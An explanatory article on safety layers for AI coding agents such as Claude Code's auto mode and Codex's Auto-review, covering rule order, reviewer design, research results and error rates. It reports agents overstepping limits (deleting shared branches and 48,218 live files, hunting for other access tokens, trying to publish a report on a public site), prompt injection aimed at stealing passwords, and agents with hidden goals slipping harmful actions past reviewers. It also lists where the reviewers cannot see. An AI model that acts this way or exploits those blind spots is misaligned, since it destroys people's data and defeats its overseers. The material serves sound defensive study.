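# Blocking the actions of AI coding agents: developer trust, explanation, override and audit

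## What a safety layer for AI agents does and why trust in it matters

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by running shell commands, editing files and sending network requests, one step after another, until it finishes the task a developer gave it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the two agents with the best-documented safeguards. A safety layer is everything outside the agent that can stop one of its actions before it runs: fixed rules, a sandbox (a technical boundary on the files and networks a command can reach), a person who approves each step, and a second model that reviews actions in that person's place.

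Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the system most programmers use to track the history of their code, and it can exist on the developer's machine, on a server the team shares, or on both. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and prepares a command to delete them. An automated reviewer stops the command because the request was vague, the deletion would be irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the local branches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In the real incident, no reviewer stepped in and the agent deleted the branches.

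### The order in which an action meets the layers

Claude Code originally asked the developer before it ran most commands or changed files. People who face many such prompts stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave this as a reason for having a model decide on approvals instead. Anthropic released its version, auto mode, on 24 March 2026, and the commentator Willison (2026) wrote about it that day in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex a month later. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise.

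Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the steps auto mode follows to decide whether to allow an action. The first step that applies determines the outcome. Fixed rules come first. A developer or administrator writes these rules as patterns, for example to forbid one command or allow the test suite to run. The program checks deny rules, then rules that require asking a human, then allow rules. Anthropic notes that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so nothing a developer types to the agent can loosen them.

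If no rule matches, most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the automated reviewer. When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a human has to approve actions again.

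This order has exceptions, several of which prevent a permissive rule from bypassing the later steps. For instance, auto mode ignores an allow rule that covers every Python command, because a Python script can do almost anything, including delete branches. The sandbox is separate from this sequence. The rules and the reviewer determine whether a command runs, and the sandbox limits what it can access while running.

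Codex's first safeguard is its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval. A command that stays inside the sandbox boundary runs without review. A command that needs to cross the boundary triggers an approval request, unless a fixed rule already covers it. The developer answers that request, or a second agent does if Auto-review is switched on. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer but not the boundary.

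*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied only 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. These are the vendor's own figures, and they would change with a tighter or looser sandbox.

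The branch deletion would take a different route through each system. In Claude Code, it reaches the reviewer unless someone has written a rule for it, because it is neither a read nor an edit to a project file. Codex's default sandbox has no network access, so the command cannot reach the server without an approval request. The order of the layers matters because later layers never check what an earlier one has let through. For example, neither automated reviewer checks a bad edit to an ordinary project file.

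### False blocks and misses

A safety layer can be wrong in two ways. A false block stops a legitimate action, and a miss lets a dangerous one run.

| | The layer allows the action | The layer blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The action is legitimate** | Correct: the agent deletes local branches that the developer named | False block (false positive): the developer did mean the server's branches, and the agent cannot delete them |
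| **The action is dangerous** | Miss (false negative): the agent deletes colleagues' branches that nobody asked it to touch | Correct block: the colleagues' branches survive |

The same deletion command can belong in either row, depending on what the developer authorised, and the command alone doesn't reveal that. A reviewer therefore has to work out what the developer meant as well as what the command does, often from a request as vague as "clean up old branches".

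Engineers express the two errors as rates. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the layer blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows. Lowering one tends to raise the other, because a reviewer that blocks every doubtful action stops more dangerous actions but also more legitimate ones.

The consequences of errors are unequal too. Anthropic argues that a false block does little harm, because it prompts the agent to reconsider and the agent usually finds another approach. That seems fair when another approach exists. But if the developer wanted the branches on the server deleted, no safer action would achieve that, so the developer would have to step in.

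### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four causes. One is overeagerness, in which an agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the developer would have allowed. Anthropic counts the branch deletion here, along with an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for another access token that might work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a case at Anthropic in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Overeagerness is hard to catch because it isn't hostile and looks like competent problem-solving taken one step too far.

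In an honest mistake, the agent misunderstands the situation, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy or someone else's branch as its own. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test copy contained 614 folder links that pointed back to the originals. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story relies on one Reddit post that has since been deleted, so the details may be unreliable. In principle, a sandbox that allowed changes only inside the test copy would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent had misunderstood, which is a good reason to have more than one safety layer.

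The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or other text that the agent reads. An agent that treats these instructions as part of its task might send the project's passwords to an address the attacker controls.

Lastly, an agent may pursue goals of its own, which researchers call misalignment. When Anthropic described the first version of auto mode, it wrote that it had not seen misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

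The two vendors differ on how well blocking works against the last cause, an agent with goals of its own. Anthropic tuned its reviewer for overeagerness and honest mistakes but holds that blocking the action is the right defence in all four cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn against counting on Auto-review to stop a model that hides its intent, because such a model may produce a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. The two positions are compatible. Blocking a visibly harmful action works whatever caused it, but an agent with goals of its own, unlike one that is merely overeager, has a reason to choose actions that look harmless.

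### What the developer, the employer and the vendor want from a block

The developer mostly wants to finish the task without losing anything. According to Trębacz and colleagues, constant approval requests for routine network calls and simple scripts frustrate users and often make long unattended runs impossible. The developer presumably wants blocks to be rare, to come with a reason, and to be lifted once they have explained what they meant.

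The developer's employer risks losing more than a few hours of one person's work, because the branches on the server may belong to colleagues and the production database serves customers. OpenAI (2026) has described how it governs its own staff's use of Codex. Administrators set requirements that users cannot override. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks a few, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Logs record the user's request, the approval decisions and the results, because ordinary security records show that a file changed or a connection opened, but not why.

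Claude Code gives employers similar powers. An administrator can turn auto mode off for everyone, or add prohibitions that hold even when a developer asks for an exception. Employers can also list the repositories, storage and domains they trust, so that the reviewer stops blocking routine internal work.

The vendor sells an agent that is worth more the longer it can work alone. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), though these users may well have been more productive already. A vendor also suffers when its agent destroys a customer's data, so it has reason to want blocks that prevent disasters but otherwise let the agent keep working. Auto mode works along these lines, instructing the agent after a block to look for a safer path instead of halting. Anthropic cautions that auto mode does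 not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which leaves a good part of the remaining risk with the developer and the employer.

In the branch case, these interests diverge once the developer replies "yes, I meant the server". The developer now wants the deletion to run, but the employer may want it blocked until whoever owns the branches has agreed. The vendor wants the matter settled without a long interruption.

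### Warranted trust, and two ways it fails

People can't check every decision the layer makes, because if they had time to do that, they could approve the actions themselves. They therefore have to trust it to some degree. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

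Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a person always trusts a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The trust is warranted only if the system's actual ability to keep that contract causes it. They propose testing this by changing the ability and seeing whether the trust changes too. If a developer trusts an automated reviewer because its notifications look polished, they would trust a much worse reviewer with the same notifications just as much. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the current reviewer happens to be good.

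A safety layer must do at least two things, stop dangerous actions and let legitimate ones run, and it may do one better than the other. It may also be reliable at catching leaked passwords but poor at judging whether a request to "clean up" includes the server. Warranted trust therefore means deciding where to rely on the layer and where to check it based on how it actually performs. A developer with that kind of trust might let an agent rewrite code overnight but still read every command that touches production.

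Trust can fail when people rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their benefit.

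Developers can rely too much on a safety layer. For example, a developer might let an agent work on a live database without checking its actions, assuming the safety layer will catch anything serious. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who used to check each action carefully by hand.

Developers who rely too little on the safety layer end up switching it off, which they can do with a mode that bypasses permission checks in Claude Code or with Full Access in Codex. By Anthropic's count in 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the bypass mode. Developers can also write an allow rule so broad that little remains to review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Both vendors attribute these habits largely to approval prompts, so they are only indirect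 evidence of how developers respond when a model wrongly blocks them.

The paper-mill comparison is also limited because an operator who rejects the controller goes back to running the machine by hand, while a developer who switches off the safety layer leaves the agent running with fewer checks (in Claude Code's bypass mode, deny rules still apply). A developer who distrusts the layer enough to switch it off therefore relies more on the agent.

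### The questions after a block

When a reviewer blocks a branch deletion, the developer will want to know why, whether they can still proceed, and who will find out. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent receives the name of a rule as the reason, with no written explanation. Claude Code lists recent blocks in a menu where the developer can approve another attempt. Codex has a command for the same purpose, but its reviewer may refuse again. If a company exports Codex's logs, its security team may be able to see the original request, the refusal and whatever the developer did next.

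## How an automated reviewer decides whether to block an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, an agent that sets out to "clean up old branches" can normally list the branches without review, but needs review to delete them from the server. The automated reviewer is a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

### What skips the reviewer in auto mode

Anthropic exempts ordinary edits in the project folder from review because every review adds a delay and Git lets the developer inspect those edits afterwards. The exceptions are a few protected paths listed in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, including Git's data, the settings of common code editors and most of Claude Code's configuration. A write to any of these goes to the reviewer even if an allow rule covers it.

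Allow rules are a weaker point because they let some actions skip the reviewer. Auto mode suspends very broad rules but keeps narrow ones, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive argument that the rule's writer didn't anticipate. For example, Git deletes a branch on a server with a push command, so a developer who has allowed every command beginning with "git push" has also allowed the deletion to run without review. A setting closes this gap by sending every shell command to the reviewer, but the developer then has to wait for a decision on each one.

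### A fast filter and a slower second look

In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, the reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking reads the conversation and the proposed action and answers with a single word, yes to block or no to allow. Most actions pass this filter and run at once. If the filter flags an action, the model rereads the same material with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

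Anthropic uses two stages so that the reviewer reasons at length only when there is some doubt about an action. Reasoning at length about every action would be slow and expensive, and always answering instantly would block too much legitimate work. The second stage's input is almost identical to the first's, so the system can reuse most of the computation, which lowers the cost.

Anthropic tuned the filter towards blocking because no later stage checks a dangerous action that the filter passes. If the filter flags a harmless action, the second stage can still allow it, and the developer loses only a little time. The second stage clears most of these false alarms, but it also allows a few dangerous actions that the filter had flagged.

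The filter would probably flag the branch deletion, since the command destroys something on a shared server. The second stage then follows a fixed procedure. It checks the action against the rules on what to block, looks for an exception that covers it, and determines whether the developer authorised it. The request was too vague to count as authorisation, so the reviewer blocks the command.

Some of this has changed since March. The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the developer has chosen for the agent. In most sessions, it scores each action on an internal severity scale and no longer writes an explanation. Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear how that score fits with the two stages. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a recent version in *Shall We Approve?* and still describe a two-stage reviewer, but they cite the March article for the design.

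### What the reviewer reads and what Anthropic withholds

The reviewer reads the developer's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the results of its actions, such as file contents, web pages and command output.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. For example, an agent that wants to delete a branch might write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier, and a reviewer that read the claim might accept it. Anthropic removes tool results because an attacker's text would arrive through them. If a file instructs the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation" and the agent obeys, the reviewer can judge the action without seeing the file, because the developer never asked for passwords to go to an outside address.

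Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer the agent's messages and the results, which made it worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic attributes this to the longer transcript, which is harder to read and gives the agent more room to frame its own conduct. A reviewer that saw only actions, without the developer's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the developer had plainly requested.

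Because the reviewer doesn't see command output, it often can't tell where something came from. When the agent listed the branches, the output may have shown that all of them were two years old and belonged to the developer. From the command alone, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent took the branch names from that list or made them up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to prompt injection. It has also added a rule for one such case: the reviewer blocks the deletion of a folder if its path appears in the command only as a variable whose value came from earlier output. The agent can get past this block by writing out the actual path, which the reviewer can then check against its other rules.

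Code that the agent didn't write is harder for the reviewer to judge. When an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has the script's text, because writing it was an action, and is instructed to judge that text regardless of how innocent the command looks. When the agent runs a script that was already in the project, the reviewer sees the command but not the script's contents, even if the agent has just read them.

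Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, including CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent also reads. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the state of the Git repository and gives the reviewer the result. According to Anthropic, auto mode also checks whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted repository. Some of this information comes from Claude Code itself, which makes it hard for an attacker's web page to forge. Anthropic refuses to take the reviewer's allow rules from a project's own settings files because a downloaded project could include its own rules, but the same risk applies to CLAUDE.md, which a downloaded project can also include.

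The agent still reads everything the reviewer doesn't, so an attacker can mislead it. A separate probe scans each result before the agent receives it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the probe and then steer the agent into an action that the reviewer classifies as both safe and wanted.

### The same deletion in Codex

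In Codex, the deletion needs approval because it has to run outside the sandbox. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second Codex agent that only decides whether the action should run. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the two agents are separate because the main agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

This reviewer gets more evidence than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI, it receives the exact request and a condensed transcript with the developer's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. In the branch case, it might read the list of branches and find that three of them belong to a colleague, or that all of them are obsolete.

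Extra evidence can also mislead the reviewer, since the outputs may contain an attacker's text and the updates contain the agent's version of events. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers in red-teaming exercises (deliberate attempts to break a system) misled Auto-review into approving commands that it should have stopped. They don't attribute those cases to tool outputs in particular, so their findings don't show which vendor made the better choice.

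The Codex reviewer returns a status, a risk level from low to critical, an estimate of how far the user has authorised the action, and a written rationale, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user's authorisation is strong enough. Deleting shared branches in response to a vague request would presumably score high on risk and low on authorisation.

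In April 2026 the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, stronger models were better at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July, so these details may have changed.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Any action that no fixed rule settles, apart from most reads and most edits in the project folder | An action that needs approval, usually because it would leave the sandbox |
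| **Evidence** | The developer's messages, the agent's actions (without simple lookups), CLAUDE.md, and a few facts such as the state of the Git repository | The developer's messages, the agent's visible updates, its actions and their outputs, the exact request, and occasional read-only checks |
| **Output** | Allow or block, in most sessions without a written explanation | Approve or deny, with a risk level, an estimate of authorisation and a rationale |
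| **Blind spots** | File contents and command output, including scripts that were already in the project; ordinary project edits; commands that an allow rule covers | Everything that happens inside the sandbox; commands that an allow rule covers; requests that look harmless because the agent hides its intent |

Auto mode and auto-review would probably both fail to block a build command that quietly deletes source code. Auto mode reviews the command but can't see the instructions in the build file. Auto-review could read the build file, but Codex never sends it the command because the deletion happens inside the sandbox.

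### How the reviewer infers permission

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clean up the PR", a pull request with a dozen small, untidy commits (saved sets of changes). The agent combines them into one commit. The new history no longer matches the copy on the server, so an ordinary push fails, and the agent proposes a force-push, which would overwrite the server's copy. If a colleague has added commits to that branch in the meantime, the force-push can erase them.

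Anthropic tells its reviewer that an action can be related to the user's goal without the user having authorised it. The force-push therefore isn't authorised just because it helps to produce the tidier pull request the developer wanted. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The developer's message counts as permission only if it describes the exact action directly and specifically. Anthropic gives the example that "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

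The same rule governs the branch deletion, since it covers deleting branches on a server as well as force-pushing. It requires the user to name both the destructive operation and its target. A developer who writes "delete the branches old-login and old-search on the server" has met this requirement, but one who writes "yes, go ahead and tidy up" probably hasn't.

Anthropic also says the reviewer should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction, and shouldn't take approval of one action as permission for similar ones. Sometimes the developer has to name a consequence of the action. If a push would make an automated build send a password somewhere new, "push this" isn't enough, because the developer may not know what the build will do.

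A developer can also withdraw permission during the conversation. If the developer says "don't push" or "wait until I review", the reviewer blocks matching actions that it would otherwise allow. The restriction holds until the developer lifts it, even if the agent believes the review has happened. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, which the reviewer rereads each time, so it may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. A fixed deny rule still applies after the conversation is condensed.

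The reviewer doesn't always apply these standards. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had allowed. In most cases, the reviewer had recognised the danger but treated something resembling approval, such as "clean up the PR", as consent for more than it covered. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is probably the hardest part of the reviewer's job, because it can see a force-push in the command but has to infer what someone meant by a casual request.

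A strict standard is also hard for developers to meet. Someone who doesn't know that tidying a pull request can involve a force-push can't name it in advance, and will learn about it when the reviewer blocks it. OpenAI's approach may be more lenient, because its reviewer grades authorisation on a scale and weighs it against the risk. In principle, a fairly clear request could then cover a moderately risky action, though the developer can't easily predict which actions it will cover.

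Permission is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. Claude Code's main agent can start subagents to handle parts of a task, and its instructions look like user messages to them. If the main agent decides by itself to delete the branches and gives a subagent the job, a reviewer that looks only at the subagent's conversation finds a clear order to delete them. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the developer wrote.

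### What the default policies block

In March 2026, auto mode had more than twenty default rules on what to block, which Anthropic sorted into four groups. The current list is much longer, but most of its rules still fit those groups.

The first group covers destroying data or sending it out. It includes force-pushes, mass deletion of cloud storage, irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session, and passing confidential material to outside services. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even if the developer permits it, though specific permission can clear most other blocks.

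The second group consists of actions that weaken security. An agent may not turn off logging, install a key that gives someone lasting access to the machine, or change its own permissions. Later additions to the group include disabling a test that guards a security feature and launching another agent without human approval or a sandbox.

The third group covers things the agent has no reason to trust or use, such as code from an unknown repository, access tokens it finds by searching, and services the developer never mentioned. Anthropic more recently extended this group to include requests for the credentials of the cloud machine the agent runs on.

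The last group protects other people and their procedures. It covers releases to production, changes to shared jobs that the agent didn't create, and merges of pull requests that no human has approved.

OpenAI summarises its policy in four items: sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, broad or lasting weakening of security, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. These overlap heavily with Anthropic's first three groups. The summary has no counterpart to Anthropic's fourth group, but many actions in that group need the network, so the sandbox forces a review of them anyway. OpenAI publishes the full policy with Codex's source code, and a command in Claude Code prints Anthropic's default rules.

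Many of these rules depend on what counts as external. Auto mode trusts the project folder and the servers that Git was set up to use when the session began. It doesn't trust a server that the agent adds later, because the agent could otherwise create its own permitted destination. Everything else, including the company's other repositories, is external until someone lists it as trusted. These entries are written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic advises writing them as one would explain the company's systems to a new engineer. If a company has listed nothing, the reviewer relies on rough guesses, such as treating any machine with "prod" in its name as a production system.

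The lists also change quickly, and some changes allow more actions. In March, auto mode blocked agents from pushing directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic has since relaxed this rule in steps, and agents may now push to almost any branch of the repository they are working in if the contents pass the other checks.

### Judging a command by its effects

Auto mode and Auto-review both decide before the command runs, so they have to predict what it will do. Wu and colleagues use the common command "make clean", which removes the leftovers of earlier builds, to show why this prediction can fail. What the command deletes depends on the Makefile, a file of build instructions in the project. It deletes a folder of temporary files in one project, but the source code and the Git history in another. A reviewer that reads only the command gets the same input in both cases.

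Their system, CAPER, runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and Wu and colleagues disconnect it from the network. For each command, CAPER goes through these steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command, records which files and connections the command opens, and holds back the output.
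3. It condenses the record into a short report of what changed, what the command tried to contact, and whether it read passwords or other protected files.
4. A separate model reads the developer's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether these effects fall within the request.
5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

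The third step matters because the raw record is far too long and mostly irrelevant. On one set of tasks, the raw record had a median size of 62.5 kilobytes, compared with 0.9 kilobytes for the report.

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which an agent would cause a specific harm, such as leaking a password, by doing what it was asked. In the second, YoloFS-Ext, they hid the harm inside a tool that the developer asks the agent to run. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block of the safe version is a false block.

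| | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Claude Code with auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Code with CAPER instead | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own setup | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which share the same agent and the same reviewing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The gap between them is very large on YoloFS-Ext but modest on SABER, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Because the reviewing model isn't Anthropic's, the table compares two designs and doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. Wu and colleagues also built YoloFS-Ext around the same weakness that CAPER addresses, and they ran each system only once per task.

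A further experiment shows that CAPER's reviewer can prevent much of the harm without seeing what a script does, but only by blocking many harmless scripts as well. Without the report of observed effects, the reviewer let 17.6% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of their safe counterparts. When a model read the project's files and predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. False blocks fell to 1% only when the reviewer was given the observed effects.

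With the report, the reviewer did even better when it saw only the command and not the conversation. Harm fell from 7.8% to 1.0%, without any false blocks. This fits Anthropic's finding that longer transcripts made its reviewer worse. But in YoloFS-Ext the damage always falls on a file that the request doesn't mention, so the reviewer hardly needs to know what the developer wanted. The result would probably not carry over to a request like "clean up old branches", where the right decision depends on what the developer meant.

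It also matters who judges the effects. The researchers compared CAPER with YoloFS, an earlier system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo any damage. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

CAPER adds about half a second to each command it allows, on top of roughly three seconds for the model's decision. On SABER, the agent also safely completed fewer tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than with no reviewer (57.4%), because it more often declined a task or stopped to ask.

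More fundamentally, CAPER can undo only what happens inside the container. In the branch example, the deletion happens on a server that the container can't reach. The report would show a failed connection, and the reviewer would again have to work out what the developer meant. A malicious program could also detect the test environment and delay its harmful actions, and Wu and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt in this way. They left Codex out of the comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside its default sandbox, where Auto-review wouldn't check it.

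### Judging a sequence of actions

Actions that are each acceptable alone can together produce an unacceptable result. An agent might copy customer records into a folder of test data, commit the folder an hour later, and then make the repository public at the developer's request. A reviewer that considers each action separately could allow all three.

The existing systems partly guard against this. Both reviewers can see earlier steps when they judge the current one, and auto mode treats several commands joined in one line as a single action. Auto mode also reviews everything a subagent did once the subagent finishes, but by then the actions have run, so a bad verdict only triggers a warning to the main agent.

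OpenAI took the idea further in a July 2026 post on long-horizon models, which work on one task for long periods. There, the monitor judges the agent's whole course of action. It could detect a pattern that no single command reveals, but it could do so too late, since the pattern may become clear only after some of the steps have run. Such a monitor therefore works best alongside a way to pause the agent and undo its work, and it can't replace a reviewer that blocks obviously dangerous commands before they run.

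The longer an agent works, the more the reviewer has to read, and Anthropic's tests suggest that extra material can make a reviewer's judgement worse. A model can also read only so much text at once. Anthropic notes that a conversation can exceed this limit for auto mode's reviewer, which may then refuse a network request for that reason alone.

A monitor that reads the full sequence of actions still covers only what the agent does. Chain-of-thought monitoring instead reads the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary. Action monitoring may catch a forbidden action even when the model hides its intentions in its reasoning, and chain-of-thought monitoring may reveal the purpose of actions that all look innocent.

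## How often automated blocks are wrong

To measure false blocks and misses, testers need a set of actions and the right decision for each one. Legitimate actions are easy to collect because agents propose thousands every day, but dangerous ones are rare, so testers have to either invent them or wait for agents to attempt them. The vendors' false-block figures therefore come from ordinary work, while most of the miss rates come from small or artificial sets.

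### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions and published the results in March 2026. The first set was 10,000 actions from its own employees' use of Claude Code. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or which were discovered afterwards. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

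| | False blocks (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus slower second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check reduces false blocks from about 850 to about 40 in the 10,000 actions, but it roughly triples the rate at which the system misses actions it should block. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions "the honest number".

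That number is based on only nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and there are two reasons to think the true miss rate is higher than 17%. The set contains only dangerous actions that somebody noticed, and the reviewer may also miss actions too subtle for an employee to notice. Anthropic also used its collection of overeager actions to tune the filter and to decide what the reviewer should read, so the reviewer may do better on these cases than on new ones.

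The false-block rate comes from a much larger sample, but from only one company. A company that hasn't told auto mode which servers and storage it trusts will probably see more false blocks than Anthropic's staff did. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the blocked actions were legitimate. It has since changed the reviewer's model, rules and evidence, but it gave no new false-block rate when it announced auto mode as the default in August 2026.

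### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published in April 2026, Auto-review blocked 7 actions, which was 1% of the 720 it reviewed and 0.07% of all 10,000. A looser sandbox would lower the 0.07% even if the reviewer didn't improve. Neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of its 10,000 actions needed review.

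To measure how often Auto-review blocks actions that users would approve, OpenAI ran it on requests that its employees had approved in March 2026. It approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% may include correct blocks as well as false ones, because users also approve dangerous actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of all permission prompts.

Suppose the reviewer blocks 9 of 1,000 requests that users approved, and 3 of the 9 would have leaked a password. Six of the blocks are false and three correct a user's mistake, but OpenAI's measure counts all nine as errors. It also counts the approval of a dangerous request as a success if the user approved it too, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The rate of false blocks among these requests is therefore probably at most 0.9%, and that figure doesn't measure how often the reviewer approves dangerous requests.

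OpenAI estimated misses on synthetic cases instead. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of the prompt injections, but that figure covers only attacks that ran an attacker's code, stole secrets or uploaded data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the share fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, many of the extra misses are disagreements about what counts as dangerous.

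On a third test, the hard version of MonitoringBench, Auto-review scored 96.1%. A run counted as a success if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than rejecting the right one. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in any of these tests, so readers can't work out how uncertain the percentages are.

Auto-review's 90.3% came from OpenAI's invented cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the 83% of real overeager actions that Anthropic's auto mode caught. Auto mode also scored higher on invented cases than on real ones, catching 94.3% of the synthetic leaks.

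### Why most blocks can be wrong even when false blocks are rare

A developer who has just seen a block wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on both the error rates and how common dangerous actions are.

Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, r the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer blocks, and f the share of legitimate actions that it blocks. Correct blocks then make up r·p of all actions, and false blocks make up f·(1 − p). So:

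share of blocks that are right = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Anthropic's figures give r = 0.83 and f = 0.004. For 100,000 actions, the formula works out as follows.

| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks | False blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 170 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2 | 2% |

Nearly all actions are legitimate in every row, so the number of false blocks hardly changes, while the number of correct blocks falls with the number of dangerous actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five in six blocks are wrong, even though the reviewer allows 99.6% of legitimate actions.

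Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a figure for p, so it isn't clear which row is closest to ordinary work. The uncertainty about r matters less, because any value from 0.70 to 0.91 would keep the share of correct blocks in the middle row between about 15% and 19%. Halving the false-block rate would raise that share to 29%. With the fast filter alone, only about 1% of blocks would be correct, so the second look makes a block much more credible.

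A reviewer can still be worth using when only a small share of its blocks are correct. In the middle row, it stops 83 dangerous actions and makes 400 false blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agent can recover from a false block without help.

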